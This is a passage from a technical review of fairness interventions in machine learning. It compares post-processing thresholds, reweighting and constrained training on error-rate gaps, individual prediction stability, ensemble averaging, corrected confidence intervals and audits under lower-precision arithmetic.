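Later work supports the main result when fairness is measured by differences in selection rates instead of equalized odds. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) compared thresholds with an in-processing method on Adult. It tried 100 × 100 combinations of thresholds on a logistic regression model and kept those that no other combination beat on both accuracy and fairness. These were clearly better than the in-processing method at every trade-off. The paper chose and scored the thresholds on the same test set, which overstates their advantage, but the effect should be small with 40,222 test cases.

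Thresholds are less useful when an institution needs scores instead of decisions, as when a judge reads a risk score. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark that compares methods at equal levels of fairness violation, found that both Cruz and Hardt's thresholds and Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training performed significantly worse when evaluated on scores. Neither method is designed for that purpose. A training method that directly penalizes unfair scores lost no performance at any level of violation.

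Combining interventions doesn't seem to help much. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models under an equalized-odds constraint until their gap was small enough, then post-processed them. On the census income task and ENEM, another tabular dataset, the combination usually performed between the two methods used separately. If both methods mainly move cutoffs, applying one after the other would add little.

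Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, did include reweighting, but in an unusually noisy setting. They trained models on differentially private synthetic data, which are artificial records generated with enough noise to limit the influence of any real person's record. Their benchmark covers Adult, COMPAS, the Utah census income data and a simulated dataset. Reweighting reliably reduced gaps, particularly in selection rates, but often lowered accuracy somewhat. Two post-processing methods, including the one by Hardt and colleagues, tended to offer the best trade-offs. Constrained training was nearly as accurate as using no intervention but reduced the gap less. Its accuracy was high partly because the constraint was looser, so the result isn't evidence that constrained training loses less accuracy for the same reduction in the gap.

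### Who gains and who loses over repeated runs

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) is the most extensive repeated-run comparison that includes reweighting. It tested eight interventions on 32 tasks, each pairing one of four model types with one of eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. It ran each intervention on 20 random splits of the data and compared the results with 20 runs of the unmodified models, so the findings don't depend on a single unusual baseline.

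The table shows averages over the 32 tasks. A positive prediction is the favorable outcome, such as a high income or no new arrest. Adversarial debiasing, an in-processing method, trains a model so that a second model can't predict a person's group from the first model's predictions.

| | Unmodified | Reweighting | Equalized-odds post-processing | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, privileged group | 48.9% | 44.6% | 46.5% | 46.2% |
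| Selection rate, unprivileged group | 34.8% | 38.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| True positive rate, privileged group | 70.4% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 65.4% |
| True positive rate, unprivileged group | 60.5% | 66.1% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| False positive rate, privileged group | 33.4% | 29.1% | 32.3% | 33.4% |
| False positive rate, unprivileged group | 22.9% | 26.7% | 28.7% | 23.5% |

Reweighting raised the unprivileged group's average true positive rate by more than 5 points and lowered the privileged group's by almost 6. The gap between them went from 9.9 points in favor of the privileged group to 1.5 in favor of the unprivileged group. Post-processing left 2.9 points of the original gap. The difference in false positive rates fell from 10.5 points to 2.4 with reweighting and 3.6 with post-processing. This is a surprisingly good result for reweighting, which isn't designed to equalize error rates. But gaps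 in opposite directions on different tasks can cancel out when averaged, so these averages don't show how close either method came to equalized odds on a typical task.

The counts of individual tasks are more reliable on this point. Reweighting significantly raised the unprivileged group's selection rate on 21 of 32 tasks and never significantly lowered it. It lowered the privileged group's rate on 22 and never raised it. Post-processing raised the unprivileged group's selection rate on 22 tasks and lowered the privileged group's on 17. It affected true positive rates less consistently, significantly raising the unprivileged group's rate on 14 tasks and lowering it on 3. A method that randomizes or moves a group to a worse point on its ROC curve can easily have this effect.

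Across all eight interventions, the unprivileged group's selection rate rose significantly in 164 of 256 comparisons and fell significantly in 8. The privileged group's rate fell significantly in 133 and rose significantly in 19. If the interventions had no effect, about 6 of the 256 comparisons would show a significant change in each direction by chance, so the unprivileged group's 8 decreases could be mostly noise, but the overall pattern can't be. The significance tests are somewhat too lenient because the splits overlap, but not by enough to explain differences this large.

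The paper calls the pattern a zero-sum trade-off, because one group's gains come with the other's losses. In earlier studies of images and text, by contrast, interventions often closed gaps by making predictions worse for everyone. One possible reason for the difference is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, so a constraint that holds in training may not hold on new cases. On the tabular tasks, models got 9% of their training cases wrong on average, and the interventions affected the groups in much the same way in training as in testing.

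With two protected attributes, such as sex and race, the same pattern held for the most and least privileged of the four groups. The most privileged group's selection rate fell in 41 of 84 comparisons, and the least privileged group's rose in 57. The second most privileged group's rate rose in 23 and fell in 25, so its members' chances of selection depended heavily on which intervention the developer chose.

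To avoid losses for the privileged group, the paper also tested applying MirrorFair, its strongest intervention, only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else. Accuracy was statistically unchanged on 28 of 32 tasks, but the gap in selection rates was significantly larger than with ordinary MirrorFair on 16. The average selection rate also rose by 3.3 points instead of 2.3, which a lender with a fixed budget might not be able to afford.

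A simpler alternative set a threshold for the unprivileged group so that its selection rate would match the privileged group's. The paper rejects this method because it was less accurate than MirrorFair on 24 of 32 tasks. But it also left a significantly smaller gap in selection rates on 19 tasks and a larger one on only 4. The paper was therefore comparing methods that enforced different degrees of equality, which is one of the errors Cruz and Hardt had described two years earlier. A fair test would relax the threshold until both methods left the same gap, but the paper doesn't report one.

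MirrorFair trains models on two versions of the data and combines their predictions. This gives it another advantage, because combining models can reduce variance even without a fairness constraint. To separate this effect from that of the fairness intervention, a researcher would need to compare MirrorFair with a combination of the same number of unmodified models. None of these studies did so, and none measured how often two runs of the same intervention gave the same person the same prediction.

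### When thresholds fail in practice

The strong results for post-processing depend on choosing the thresholds carefully. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a popular implementation of post-processing, to 21 combinations of model and dataset, with statistical parity as the target. The gap shrank in 9 of the 14 combinations with a baseline gap above 20 points and grew in the other 5. It also grew in 3 of the 4 combinations with a baseline gap below 5 points.

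Four of the five failures with large baseline gaps came from tiny groups. Narla measured the gap between the most and least favored racial groups, and the COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A single prediction can move a one-person group's selection rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test cases, the gap shrank after intervention for all three COMPAS models and all three census income models. With gradient boosting on the census data, it fell from 30.2 to 7.8 points, but had appeared to rise to 37.3 when the small groups were included.

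The remaining failure was a random forest trained to predict students' results. The software had chosen its thresholds on the same data the forest was trained on. A random forest can memorize its training data, and this one got every training case right, so its training scores were a poor guide to how it would score new students. With those thresholds, the gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on data the forest hadn't seen, the gap fell to 0.7. The dataset has only 395 students, and if a fifth of them were used for testing, the gap would have a standard error of about 11 points, so a result as low as 0.7 is partly luck. On MEPS, which is much larger, the gap rose to 25.3 points with thresholds chosen on the training data and fell to 3.7 with thresholds chosen on data the model hadn't seen. Cruz and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing thresholds on separate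 validation data.

The cases with small baseline gaps are harder to interpret. The three increases were only 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, each from a single run. Besides adding a fairness constraint, the intervention changed the threshold for predicting default. The original models used a standard threshold, while the software searched for thresholds with the best balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on people who default and on people who don't. On a dataset of farm loans, this raised the predicted default rate from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, when only 5% of borrowers defaulted. The gap between two groups can easily grow when a model flags eight times as many people.

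A similar change produced a misleading success on Lending Club, a dataset of consumer loans. Before the intervention, gradient boosting predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. Afterwards the ratio was almost exactly 1, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, twice the true rate. Narla acknowledges that separating the effect of the fairness constraint from that of the changed thresholds would require a model with thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy and no fairness constraint. Unprocessing would provide such a model.

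Narla also found that post-processing can add to run-to-run variance. Supposedly identical runs gave different results, even though every classifier had a fixed seed, because the software randomizes between two thresholds using a separate seed that had been left unset. Setting that seed made the results repeatable by producing the same draw each time, but the predictions are still randomized.

An intervention can give repeatable results and still leave large gaps between groups. In the early-warning system that *Fairness Theatre* examined, the mitigation step for residency changed 706 predictions, all for international students, but left their false positive rate more than 33 percentage points above the 43.8% rate for domestic students. The step for gender changed no predictions, although the false positive rate was 56.1% for women and 40.6% for men.

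## What the interventions do to individual predictions

An intervention can make two groups' error rates more similar while leaving more individual decisions to chance. Some interventions do this by design, because they use a random draw to decide certain cases.

### Randomized thresholds

Exact equalized odds often requires a lender to approve applicants who score between two thresholds with a fixed probability p. If the lender drew twice for one of these applicants, the two decisions would match with probability:

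p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.7, the person's self-consistency is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 when the model and the score stay the same and only the draw changes. Cooper and colleagues use 0.75 as an example floor, which self-consistency would reach only if p were above about 0.85 or below about 0.15.

The random zone can cover much of a group. In the invented lending example from the previous section, 40% of Group A's defaulters and 48% of its good borrowers score between the strict and lenient thresholds and have a one-in-four chance of approval. Each of these applicants has a self-consistency of 0.625, and a second draw would reverse the decision for 15% to 18% of Group A. The random draw is needed only to close the last 8 points of the gap, so a looser constraint would avoid all of this arbitrariness.

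*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem with real US credit scores. Under randomized thresholds, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite having almost the same risk of default as the applicant with 25. Black applicants in the score range where their group's decisions were randomized had a 97.2% chance, which gives a self-consistency of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for white applicants in their group's range.

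Small and colleagues replaced the fixed probability with one that rises gradually with the score. Accuracy and the equalized-odds gap barely changed, and the applicant with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25. This treats similar applicants more alike, but it doesn't necessarily make decisions less random. A gradual rise moves a group less far below its ROC curve than a fixed probability on the same interval, so it needs a wider interval to reach the same error rates. A straight-line rise needs an interval about 1.7 times as wide if applicants are evenly spread, the ROC curve bends evenly and the fixed probability is 0.5. Two random draws then disagree for a third of the people in the interval instead of half, but the interval contains 1.7 times as many people, so about 15% more decisions change between draws.

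Constrained training also randomizes predictions when it produces a mixture of models. If the mixture uses one model for a quarter of predictions and another for the rest, anyone on whom the two models disagree has a self-consistency of 0.625.

### Stability across random seeds

In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, the published version of their 2023 paper, Long, Hsu and colleagues tested whether interventions make predictions less stable when only the random seed changes. They trained ten ordinary models on the same data, each with a different seed, and applied an intervention to each. They then measured how much each person's score varied among corrected models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups.

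The main example uses data from 50,000 students who took Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The models predict whether a student's humanities score is above the median. One group is white and Asian students, and the other is everyone else. By the usual measures, the interventions clearly succeeded, reducing the equalized-odds gap (the average of its two parts) from 0.28 to 0.04 while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%.

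Individual students' scores changed less favorably. Long and colleagues tested constrained training and reject-option classification, which changes predictions near the threshold in favor of the disadvantaged group and against the privileged one. With both methods, scores became more stable for the more stable half of students and much less stable for the other half. In their opening example, a student-performance task, predictions after the intervention were consistent across random seeds for roughly half the students and close to coin flips for 20%.

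One method, called Leveraging, did much better. Models corrected with it agreed on 90% of the exam cases. Chzhen and colleagues, who published it in 2019, designed it to set a fixed threshold for each group. This may explain its stability, because fixed thresholds add no randomness. But when the underlying models were random forests, its least stable predictions varied as much as any other method's.

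Part of the increase in variation arises because corrected models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which raises the standard deviation even when the decision is no less stable. Long and colleagues checked for this by rounding the ordinary models' scores to 0 or 1 before comparing. They excluded students whose scores hardly varied before or after the intervention. Among the rest, the largest group had no variation in the rounded scores before the intervention and a median standard deviation of about 0.15 afterwards.

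The interventions therefore added some instability, but only a modest amount for a typical student in that group. Ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.16 if nine of them are 1 and the other is 0.5. However, variation across seeds can miss the random draws inside a mixture of models. If the mixture gives a student a score of 0.5 with every seed, the standard deviation is zero, but picking one of its models at random still gives the student an equal chance of either prediction.

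### How a constraint can create a second best model

A fairness constraint rules out some models, but it doesn't always reduce disagreement among those that remain. Long and colleagues show this with a simple example. Each person has a single feature x, and the model approves everyone above a threshold that is the same for both groups. Without a constraint, only the threshold x = 0 has the lowest error, and its equalized-odds gap is 0.15.

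Now suppose the gap must not exceed 0.10, which rules out the threshold at 0. Moving the threshold far enough in either direction shrinks the gap, because approving everybody or nobody treats the groups alike. The best permitted thresholds are therefore one below 0 and one above it, and in this example they have the same error and the same gap. Anyone whose x lies between them is approved under one and refused under the other.

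An exact tie would be unusual in real data, but a near tie could have a similar effect. If the two thresholds' errors differ by less than the run-to-run variance, training on another sample could easily switch the choice between them.

It is less clear how much this mechanism contributes to the experimental results. A stricter constraint would normally push the two thresholds further apart and leave more people between them. But in data on 14,509 US high school students, Long and colleagues found that models under strict and loose constraints were about equally unstable, and clearly less stable than ordinary models. How the intervention works, for instance by mixing models, may matter more than how much of the gap it removes.

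### Averaging corrected models

Long and colleagues propose training several corrected models and averaging their scores. They prove that if two developers each average m independently trained models with equal weights, the probability that their scores for a given person differ by ν or more is at most:

4e^(−ν²m/2)

The limit falls exponentially as m grows, but it is loose for small ensembles. With 30 models and a difference of 0.1, it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 5% would take almost 900 models.

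The experiments were more encouraging. Long and colleagues built ten ensembles of each size from models corrected by constrained training. With 30 models per ensemble on the Brazilian data and 17 on the US data, the ensembles' least stable scores varied no more than those of single ordinary forests. Averaging m models divides the standard deviation of a score by √m, so even the largest possible standard deviation, about 0.5, falls to about 0.09 with 30 models.

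However, a stable score doesn't guarantee a stable decision. The table assumes that each corrected model gives a yes-or-no answer and that the ensemble approves a person if at least half of its 30 models do.

| Share of corrected models that approve the person | Self-consistency of one model | Self-consistency of an ensemble of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 55% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
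| 70% | 0.58 | 0.99 |

Averaging helps a lot when the models favor one prediction even slightly, but hardly at all when they split evenly. Long and colleagues also prove a result about decisions that requires few people to have ensemble scores near 0.5. They point out that corrected models mostly give scores near 0 and 1. But when the models disagree about someone, the average of their scores is near 0.5, so the condition fails for the people with the most arbitrary predictions.

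Averaging can also reopen the gap between groups. Suppose each group has three good borrowers, and each of three models approves two of the three in each group, so every model satisfies equal opportunity. If the models reject a different person each time in Group A but the same person every time in Group B, the majority vote approves all three good borrowers in Group A and only two in Group B. The ensemble's approval rates for good borrowers then differ by 33 percentage points.

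Nothing so extreme happened in the experiments, where the ensembles' average gaps were 0.06 and 0.04 on the two education datasets. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof this will hold elsewhere. A developer could instead average ordinary models first and then set group thresholds on the averaged score. Long and colleagues didn't test that order, but it would at least control the gap in the predictor used to make decisions.

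### Different interventions change different people

A developer who wants statistical parity can choose among several interventions, and the choice affects who gains and who loses. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained an ordinary neural network on each of five datasets, applied several interventions, and recorded whose predictions each one changed. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one intervention were affected by all of them.

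This measure of overlap is strict because one method that changes few predictions limits the overlap for all of them. On the credit card data, reject-option classification changed 0.4% of predictions on average, while constrained training changed 18.4%. The overlap could hardly have exceeded 2%, even if the methods had prioritized exactly the same people. On Adult, the methods changed between 9% and 19% of predictions, so a low overlap there is better evidence that they affected different people.

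Krco and colleagues also reran each method ten times. The table shows the average share of people whose predictions changed and the share whose predictions changed in every run. LFR (learning fair representations) transforms the training data to remove information about the group.

| Method | Adult: average | Adult: all ten runs | COMPAS: average | COMPAS: all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject-option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
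| Group thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 1.5% |
| LFR | 11.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% | 3.3% |
| Constrained training | 18.9% | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.7% |

The two post-processing methods, in the top rows, affected nearly the same people every time. Constrained training affected almost nobody consistently on Adult but was very consistent on COMPAS, so consistency doesn't depend only on the type of method.

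However, the comparison favors post-processing because the underlying model stayed the same. If the developer retrained that model too, its predictions would vary, and so would the group of people near the thresholds. The other methods train a new model each time, and retraining without any intervention would probably have produced some of the same changes. On Adult, more than 37% of the changes from constrained training went in the direction that widens the gap, for example by giving a man a favorable prediction. Krco and colleagues suggest that such changes may help preserve accuracy. Run-to-run variance could also explain some of them, and a comparison with a retrained unmodified model would show how many.

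The methods also differed in accuracy on Adult, from 77% for constrained training to between 82% and 83% for LFR, adversarial debiasing and reject-option classification. LFR and reject-option classification make a better comparison because they had nearly equal accuracy (81.7% and 82.3%) and similarly small gaps in selection rates. The ordinary model predicted a high income for 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women. LFR brought both rates to between 17% and 18%, while reject-option classification cut the men's rate to 9.3% and left the women's rate unchanged. Reporting only accuracy and the gap would hide the fact that only LFR increased the share of women predicted to have a high income.

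Most of the methods mainly changed the predictions the ordinary model was least confident about. These were for people close to the threshold, who are also the most likely to get a different prediction from another training run. Some of the changes therefore replace one arbitrary prediction with another, and a person who loses a favorable decision because of an intervention might also have lost it if the ordinary model had been retrained.

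### Fair models that mostly agree

Models can have small gaps in error rates between groups without giving many people conflicting predictions. Singh and Castillo built 78 Catalan scoring models whose gaps in error rates by age, sex and nationality were close to the smallest their search found. On average, any two of these models gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%.

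The minimum of about 54% that Singh and Castillo's bound gives for 78 such models comes from counting the pairs that disagree. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree. For a given average error rate e, the total number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the same number of models is wrong about everyone, or as close to that as whole numbers permit. With μ = Ke, and δ as the fractional part of μ, this gives:

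average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Models with independent errors would agree only about as often as this minimum. Agreement among the Catalan models stayed well above the minimum within each demographic group and in random subsets of 5 to 25 models.

However, predictions for a minority of people are less stable than the average. The models disagree in 9% of comparisons, all of which involve the roughly 30% of people on whom the models were not unanimous. For this group, two models disagree about 30% of the time, so average self-consistency is about 0.70, below Cooper and colleagues' floor of 0.75.

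Singh and Castillo's result is therefore closer to Long and colleagues' than the headline figures suggest. If a fifth of predictions were coin flips and the rest were perfectly stable, average agreement would be 90%, almost the same as in Catalonia. The studies also had different designs. Long and colleagues compared the same models before and after an intervention, whereas Singh and Castillo measured agreement among models that already had small gaps. They had no matching set chosen for accuracy alone, so their result doesn't show whether searching for small gaps raised or lowered agreement.

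Several other differences could have made the Catalan models more consistent:

- **Type of model.** They were linear scoring rules with whole-number weights and a fixed cutoff, so no decision depended on a random draw. Long and colleagues' most detailed results come from random forests, which they then corrected with methods that can mix models or push scores towards 0 and 1.
- **Extra constraints.** As Singh and Castillo suggest, their requirements on risk factors and gaps may have excluded many models that would have disagreed.
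- **Data preparation.** All 78 models used the same prepared data. *Data as a Lever* (2025) found that the choice of method for filling in missing values could move the share of people with conflicting predictions from 14% to 24%, so studies that prepare their data differently may report quite different levels of disagreement.

### A lowest-risk rule for disputed cases

Disagreement between models can be useful when several institutions make similar decisions. One lender may accept an applicant whom another refuses, and *Data as a Lever* warns that removing this disagreement can lead every institution to reject the same people. But a prisoner seeking parole usually has no second institution to try. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means predicting recidivism only when every model does.

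They base the rule on a principle of criminal law that doubt should benefit the defendant, and describe it as a built-in appeal. A prisoner rarely knows how the scoring works and would struggle to show that an equally good model gives a lower score. Each score also comes from a single model that staff can inspect, unlike an average.

The table compares the rule with RisCanvi, the tool in use, and with the average of ten scoring models that Singh and Castillo trained without minimizing the gaps. The results cover the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom returned to prison for a new offense within five years.

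| | RisCanvi | Single scoring model | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates (points) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest gap in false negative rates (points) | 15.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Compared with the single model, the rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people and miss about 77 more who reoffend. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this downside for public safety, though RisCanvi misses far more people who reoffend. The rule had the highest balanced accuracy of the methods they tested for resolving disagreements between models, which included averaging the models and choosing one at random.

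Some of that advantage may come from flagging fewer people. For releases after 2014, the training data contained only people who had already reoffended, because the five-year follow-up was incomplete for the rest. As a result, reoffenders made up about 55% of the training cases but 29% of the test cases. One model with a higher cutoff would also have fewer false positives and more false negatives. Singh and Castillo don't compare the rule with such a model, so the benefit of using 78 models instead of one is uncertain.

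The rule's result also depends on which models are in the set. Adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it, so a large enough set could clear almost anyone. The rule settles cases where the models are evenly split, but it can make the outcome arbitrary for people whom nearly every model would flag. Suppose 99% of all acceptable models would flag a particular prisoner. A set of 78 models drawn independently would flag that prisoner unanimously only 46% of the time (0.99⁷⁸), so two agencies with different sets would agree about half the time. If each agency instead used a single model chosen at random, they would agree 98% of the time (a self-consistency of 0.98).

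## Choosing fairness metrics and reporting a result

An intervention can shrink the gap between groups on average across training runs without making any particular deployed model fair. A deployed model can also have equal error rates across groups even though another training run would reverse many of its decisions. Researchers, auditors and applicants therefore need different measurements.

### Matching the measurement to the question

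| Question | Measurement | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Does an intervention shrink the gap? | Average paired change in the gap | Training data, seed and test set |
| How unfair a model should an institution expect from one run? | Typical size of the gap, ignoring its direction | Training data and seed |
| Is this deployed model fair? | The model's own gap, with a sampling interval | The people tested |
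| Would this person's decision survive retraining? | Share of retrained models that make the same decision | Training data and seed |

When the ordinary and modified models use the same splits and seeds, a researcher can subtract one model's gap from the other's on each split. If a test set happens to contain many difficult cases from Group B, both gaps grow and the difference between them changes little. For example, if each gap has a standard deviation of 5 points and their correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the paired difference is 3.2 points. With separate splits, it would be 7.1 points.

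An auditor has only one finished model to measure, so the main uncertainty comes from the sample of people tested.

Self-consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about a person, but an applicant needs to know the chance that another model would reverse their own decision. Suppose a lender's model refuses someone whom 86 of 101 retrained models would approve. Another run would reverse the refusal about 85% of the time, even though the applicant's self-consistency is 0.74, which sounds fairly stable. If the lender's model had approved the same applicant, the chance of a reversal would be only about 15%.

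Which error rate to compare between groups depends on which mistake does the harm. For loan applicants, the false negative rate matters most, which is the share of creditworthy applicants who are refused. For defendants, it is the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders who are predicted to reoffend. Neither rate is a share of the whole group. If the recorded outcomes are unreliable, selection rates are the alternative.

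Researchers should choose the metric before seeing the results, because an intervention that improves one metric often worsens another. If an intervention has no effect, someone who tests six independent metrics at the 5% level still has a 26% chance of finding at least one significant change. *Same Model, Different People* cites an analysis in which design and evaluation choices gave the same model very different fairness scores, so a developer could pick the choices that made the model look fairest.

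### Fairness before and after the draw

The model an institution gets depends on a random draw of the training data and the seed. A training procedure is fair before the draw if its error rates, averaged over all the models it could produce, are equal across groups, and a model is fair after the draw if its own error rates are equal across groups. Cooper and colleagues define a group's false positive rate over all possible models. Holding the training sample fixed in that definition gives the rate for a single model. *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 1999) similarly distinguishes the performance of a learning algorithm from that of the model it produces from a given dataset.

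Researchers can reasonably judge a procedure's fairness before the training sample is drawn. If the procedure gives equally qualified people in both groups the same risk of a mistake, it resembles a fair lottery. This is also the only kind of fairness a researcher can establish for a method that others will use on other data. Gaps that favor different groups at different times may also partly offset each other. If a lender retrained every month on independent samples and the gap had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation of the yearly average would be 1.4 points. In practice, successive training sets overlap, so the reduction would be smaller.

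The lottery comparison has a weakness, however, because one draw decides for everyone. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 good borrowers, and every model wrongly refuses 25% of them in one group and 20% in the other. Chance determines which group has the higher rate, so before the draw every good borrower has a 22.5% risk of refusal. If the lender drew a separate model for each applicant, it would refuse about 225 good borrowers in each group. With one model for all applicants, it would refuse about 250 in one group and 200 in the other, whichever model it drew.

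An institution can also measure its model's fairness gap before using it. If the gap is large and the institution deploys the model anyway, chance is a poor excuse. The model is not always a random draw either, since developers often train several and choose one. The average gap across all possible models may then be a poor estimate of the chosen model's gap.

For these reasons, fairness after the draw should matter more once a model is making decisions about people, and fairness before it when comparing methods. Drawing a separate model for each person from a mixture, as Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training does, isn't a good way to get both kinds of fairness, because it makes individual decisions more arbitrary.

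The distinction also applies to individuals. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good borrowers in both groups. The first lender's procedure refuses a new random 20% in each run, so every good borrower has a one-in-five risk of refusal. The second's refuses the same 20% every time, so those borrowers have no chance of a loan and the rest have no risk of refusal. Yet the second procedure has perfect self-consistency, while the first scores only 0.68.

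Consistent mistakes are easier to investigate than random ones, because an auditor can look for a feature that the wrongly refused borrowers share. Random mistakes have no such pattern, but averaging several models can remove many of them.

### A corrected interval for 50 splits

Suppose a researcher splits a dataset 50 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and trains an ordinary model and a reweighted one on each split. Reweighting shrinks the gap by 3 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points across the splits.

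The usual standard error is 5/√50, or 0.7 points, which gives a 95% interval for the reduction of 1.6 to 4.4 points. The interval excludes zero, but the calculation treats the 50 results as independent even though all the splits use the same people. On average, two training sets share 70% of their cases, and two test sets share 30%.

Nadeau and Bengio correct for the overlap by adding a term to the variance of the average:

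variance of the average = (1/J + n₂/n₁) × s²

Here J is the number of splits, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test sets, and s is the standard deviation across splits. For the 50 splits:

(1/50 + 0.3/0.7) × 5² = 11.2

The corrected standard error is the square root of 11.2, or about 3.3 points. The 95% interval runs from −3.7 to 9.7, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a modest increase in the gap.

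The extra term comes from the correlation between splits. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J), where σ² is the variance of one result. But s² averages only σ²(1 − ρ), because whatever the splits have in common doesn't show up as differences between them. Dividing the first expression by the second gives 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). Nadeau and Bengio set ρ to the share of cases used for testing, here 0.3, which gives the 0.3/0.7 in the calculation.

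That value of ρ is an approximation. It assumes the result for each test case depends on the case and the size of the training set, but not on which people are in it. If the true correlation is lower, the corrected interval is too wide. In this example, though, the correlation would have to be below about 0.065 for the interval to exclude zero.

Adding more splits barely helps. Even with infinitely many, the standard error would be 3.3 points, because the n₂/n₁ term doesn't shrink. In simulations, Nadeau and Bengio found that using more than 15 splits did little to improve their tests' ability to detect real differences. The researcher needs data on more people. If the standard deviation falls with the square root of the dataset's size, about five times as many people would be enough to make a 3-point reduction significant.

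The uncorrected figure measures how precisely the 50 splits estimate the average over every possible split of this dataset. A researcher can use it if the goal is only to describe the people in the dataset, but a claim that reweighting would also help on new data from the same population requires the wider interval.

To test their correction, Nadeau and Bengio repeatedly drew samples of 300 from 20,000 images of letters and compared two simple classifiers on each sample. The uncorrected test had a false positive rate much higher than its nominal 10%. The corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below it when the training sets were nine times as large as the test sets. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) compared many methods, and this correction with 25 splits performed best on large datasets.

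Neither study tested the correction on gaps between groups. It may be less accurate there, because a gap is a difference between two rates, and the number of people used to compute each rate changes from split to split. A researcher can check this on many simulated datasets by comparing two sets of ordinary models that differ only in their seeds. If the corrected test gives a significant change in the gap in much more than 5% of the datasets, the interval is still too narrow.

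### Auditing a model that doesn't change

An auditor who tests a finished model avoids the problem of overlapping training sets, but still needs to know how the deployer runs the model. In November 2026, *Same Model, Different People* measured how much a fairness audit changes when the model, records and decision thresholds stay fixed and only the computing setup varies.

The experiments used logistic regression, a small neural network, boosted decision trees and two language models that answered yes-or-no questions about each person. The language models had 4 billion and 24 billion parameters. The tasks were to predict income, employment, mortgage approval and whether a diabetes patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

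One set of tests changed only the arithmetic, for example by rounding numbers before multiplying them. A second set used lower-precision configurations that companies commonly use to reduce computing costs. These configurations can also round the model's weights or use different software, so their effects don't come from arithmetic alone.

Changing only the arithmetic affected very few people. The smaller language model made the same 204,204 decisions in strict 32-bit arithmetic as in the 64-bit reference. A faster mode that rounds more heavily changed 41 decisions on one type of Nvidia chip and 39 on another. Only 22 people's decisions changed on both chips, so the chip helped determine whose decision changed.

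None of these changes reversed an audit verdict in the tests the study had planned in advance. In a later check with survey weights, which make the sample more representative of California's population, one gap rose from 4.999 points to 5.01 on one chip and 5.03 on the other, crossing the study's 5-point limit.

The lower-precision configurations had larger effects. FP8, which stores numbers in 8 bits, changed 3,654 of the smaller language model's decisions, including 4.1% of those about hospital readmission. These configurations also caused the six changes in pass-or-fail verdicts mentioned earlier. Three were about hospital readmission, and the other three were about mortgages and depended on a "joint" category for applications from two people of different sex or ethnicity.

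The larger language model had two more reversals, both when its employment predictions were audited by sex. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

| | Strict 32-bit | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| People predicted to be employed | 44.7% | 54.4% |
| Selection-rate gap | 5.67 | 4.17 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 5.15 | 3.94 |
| Selection-rate gap, same number selected | 5.67 | 5.41 |
| Equalized-odds gap, same number selected | 5.15 | 4.81 |
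| Selection-rate gap, survey-weighted | 5.50 | 4.78 |
| Equalized-odds gap, survey-weighted | 3.53 | 2.71 |

With FP8, the model passed the selection-rate and equalized-odds tests, both of which it had failed with 32-bit arithmetic. But it predicted employment for many more people, which raised women's selection rate more than men's. When both versions selected the same number of people, the FP8 version failed the selection-rate test. It still passed the equalized-odds test, but the interval for the change included zero. With survey weights, the 32-bit version already passed that test. The results therefore don't show that FP8 makes the model fairer.

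At the thresholds fixed for the main analysis, all eight reversed verdicts had a sampling interval that contained the 5-point limit. For the larger model's two verdicts, the 32-bit intervals were 4.3 to 7.0 points and 3.3 to 7.0 points. The intervals contained the limit partly because the affected gaps were already close to 5 points, and ranking the verdicts by their distance from the limit identifies the reversals about as well as checking the intervals does.

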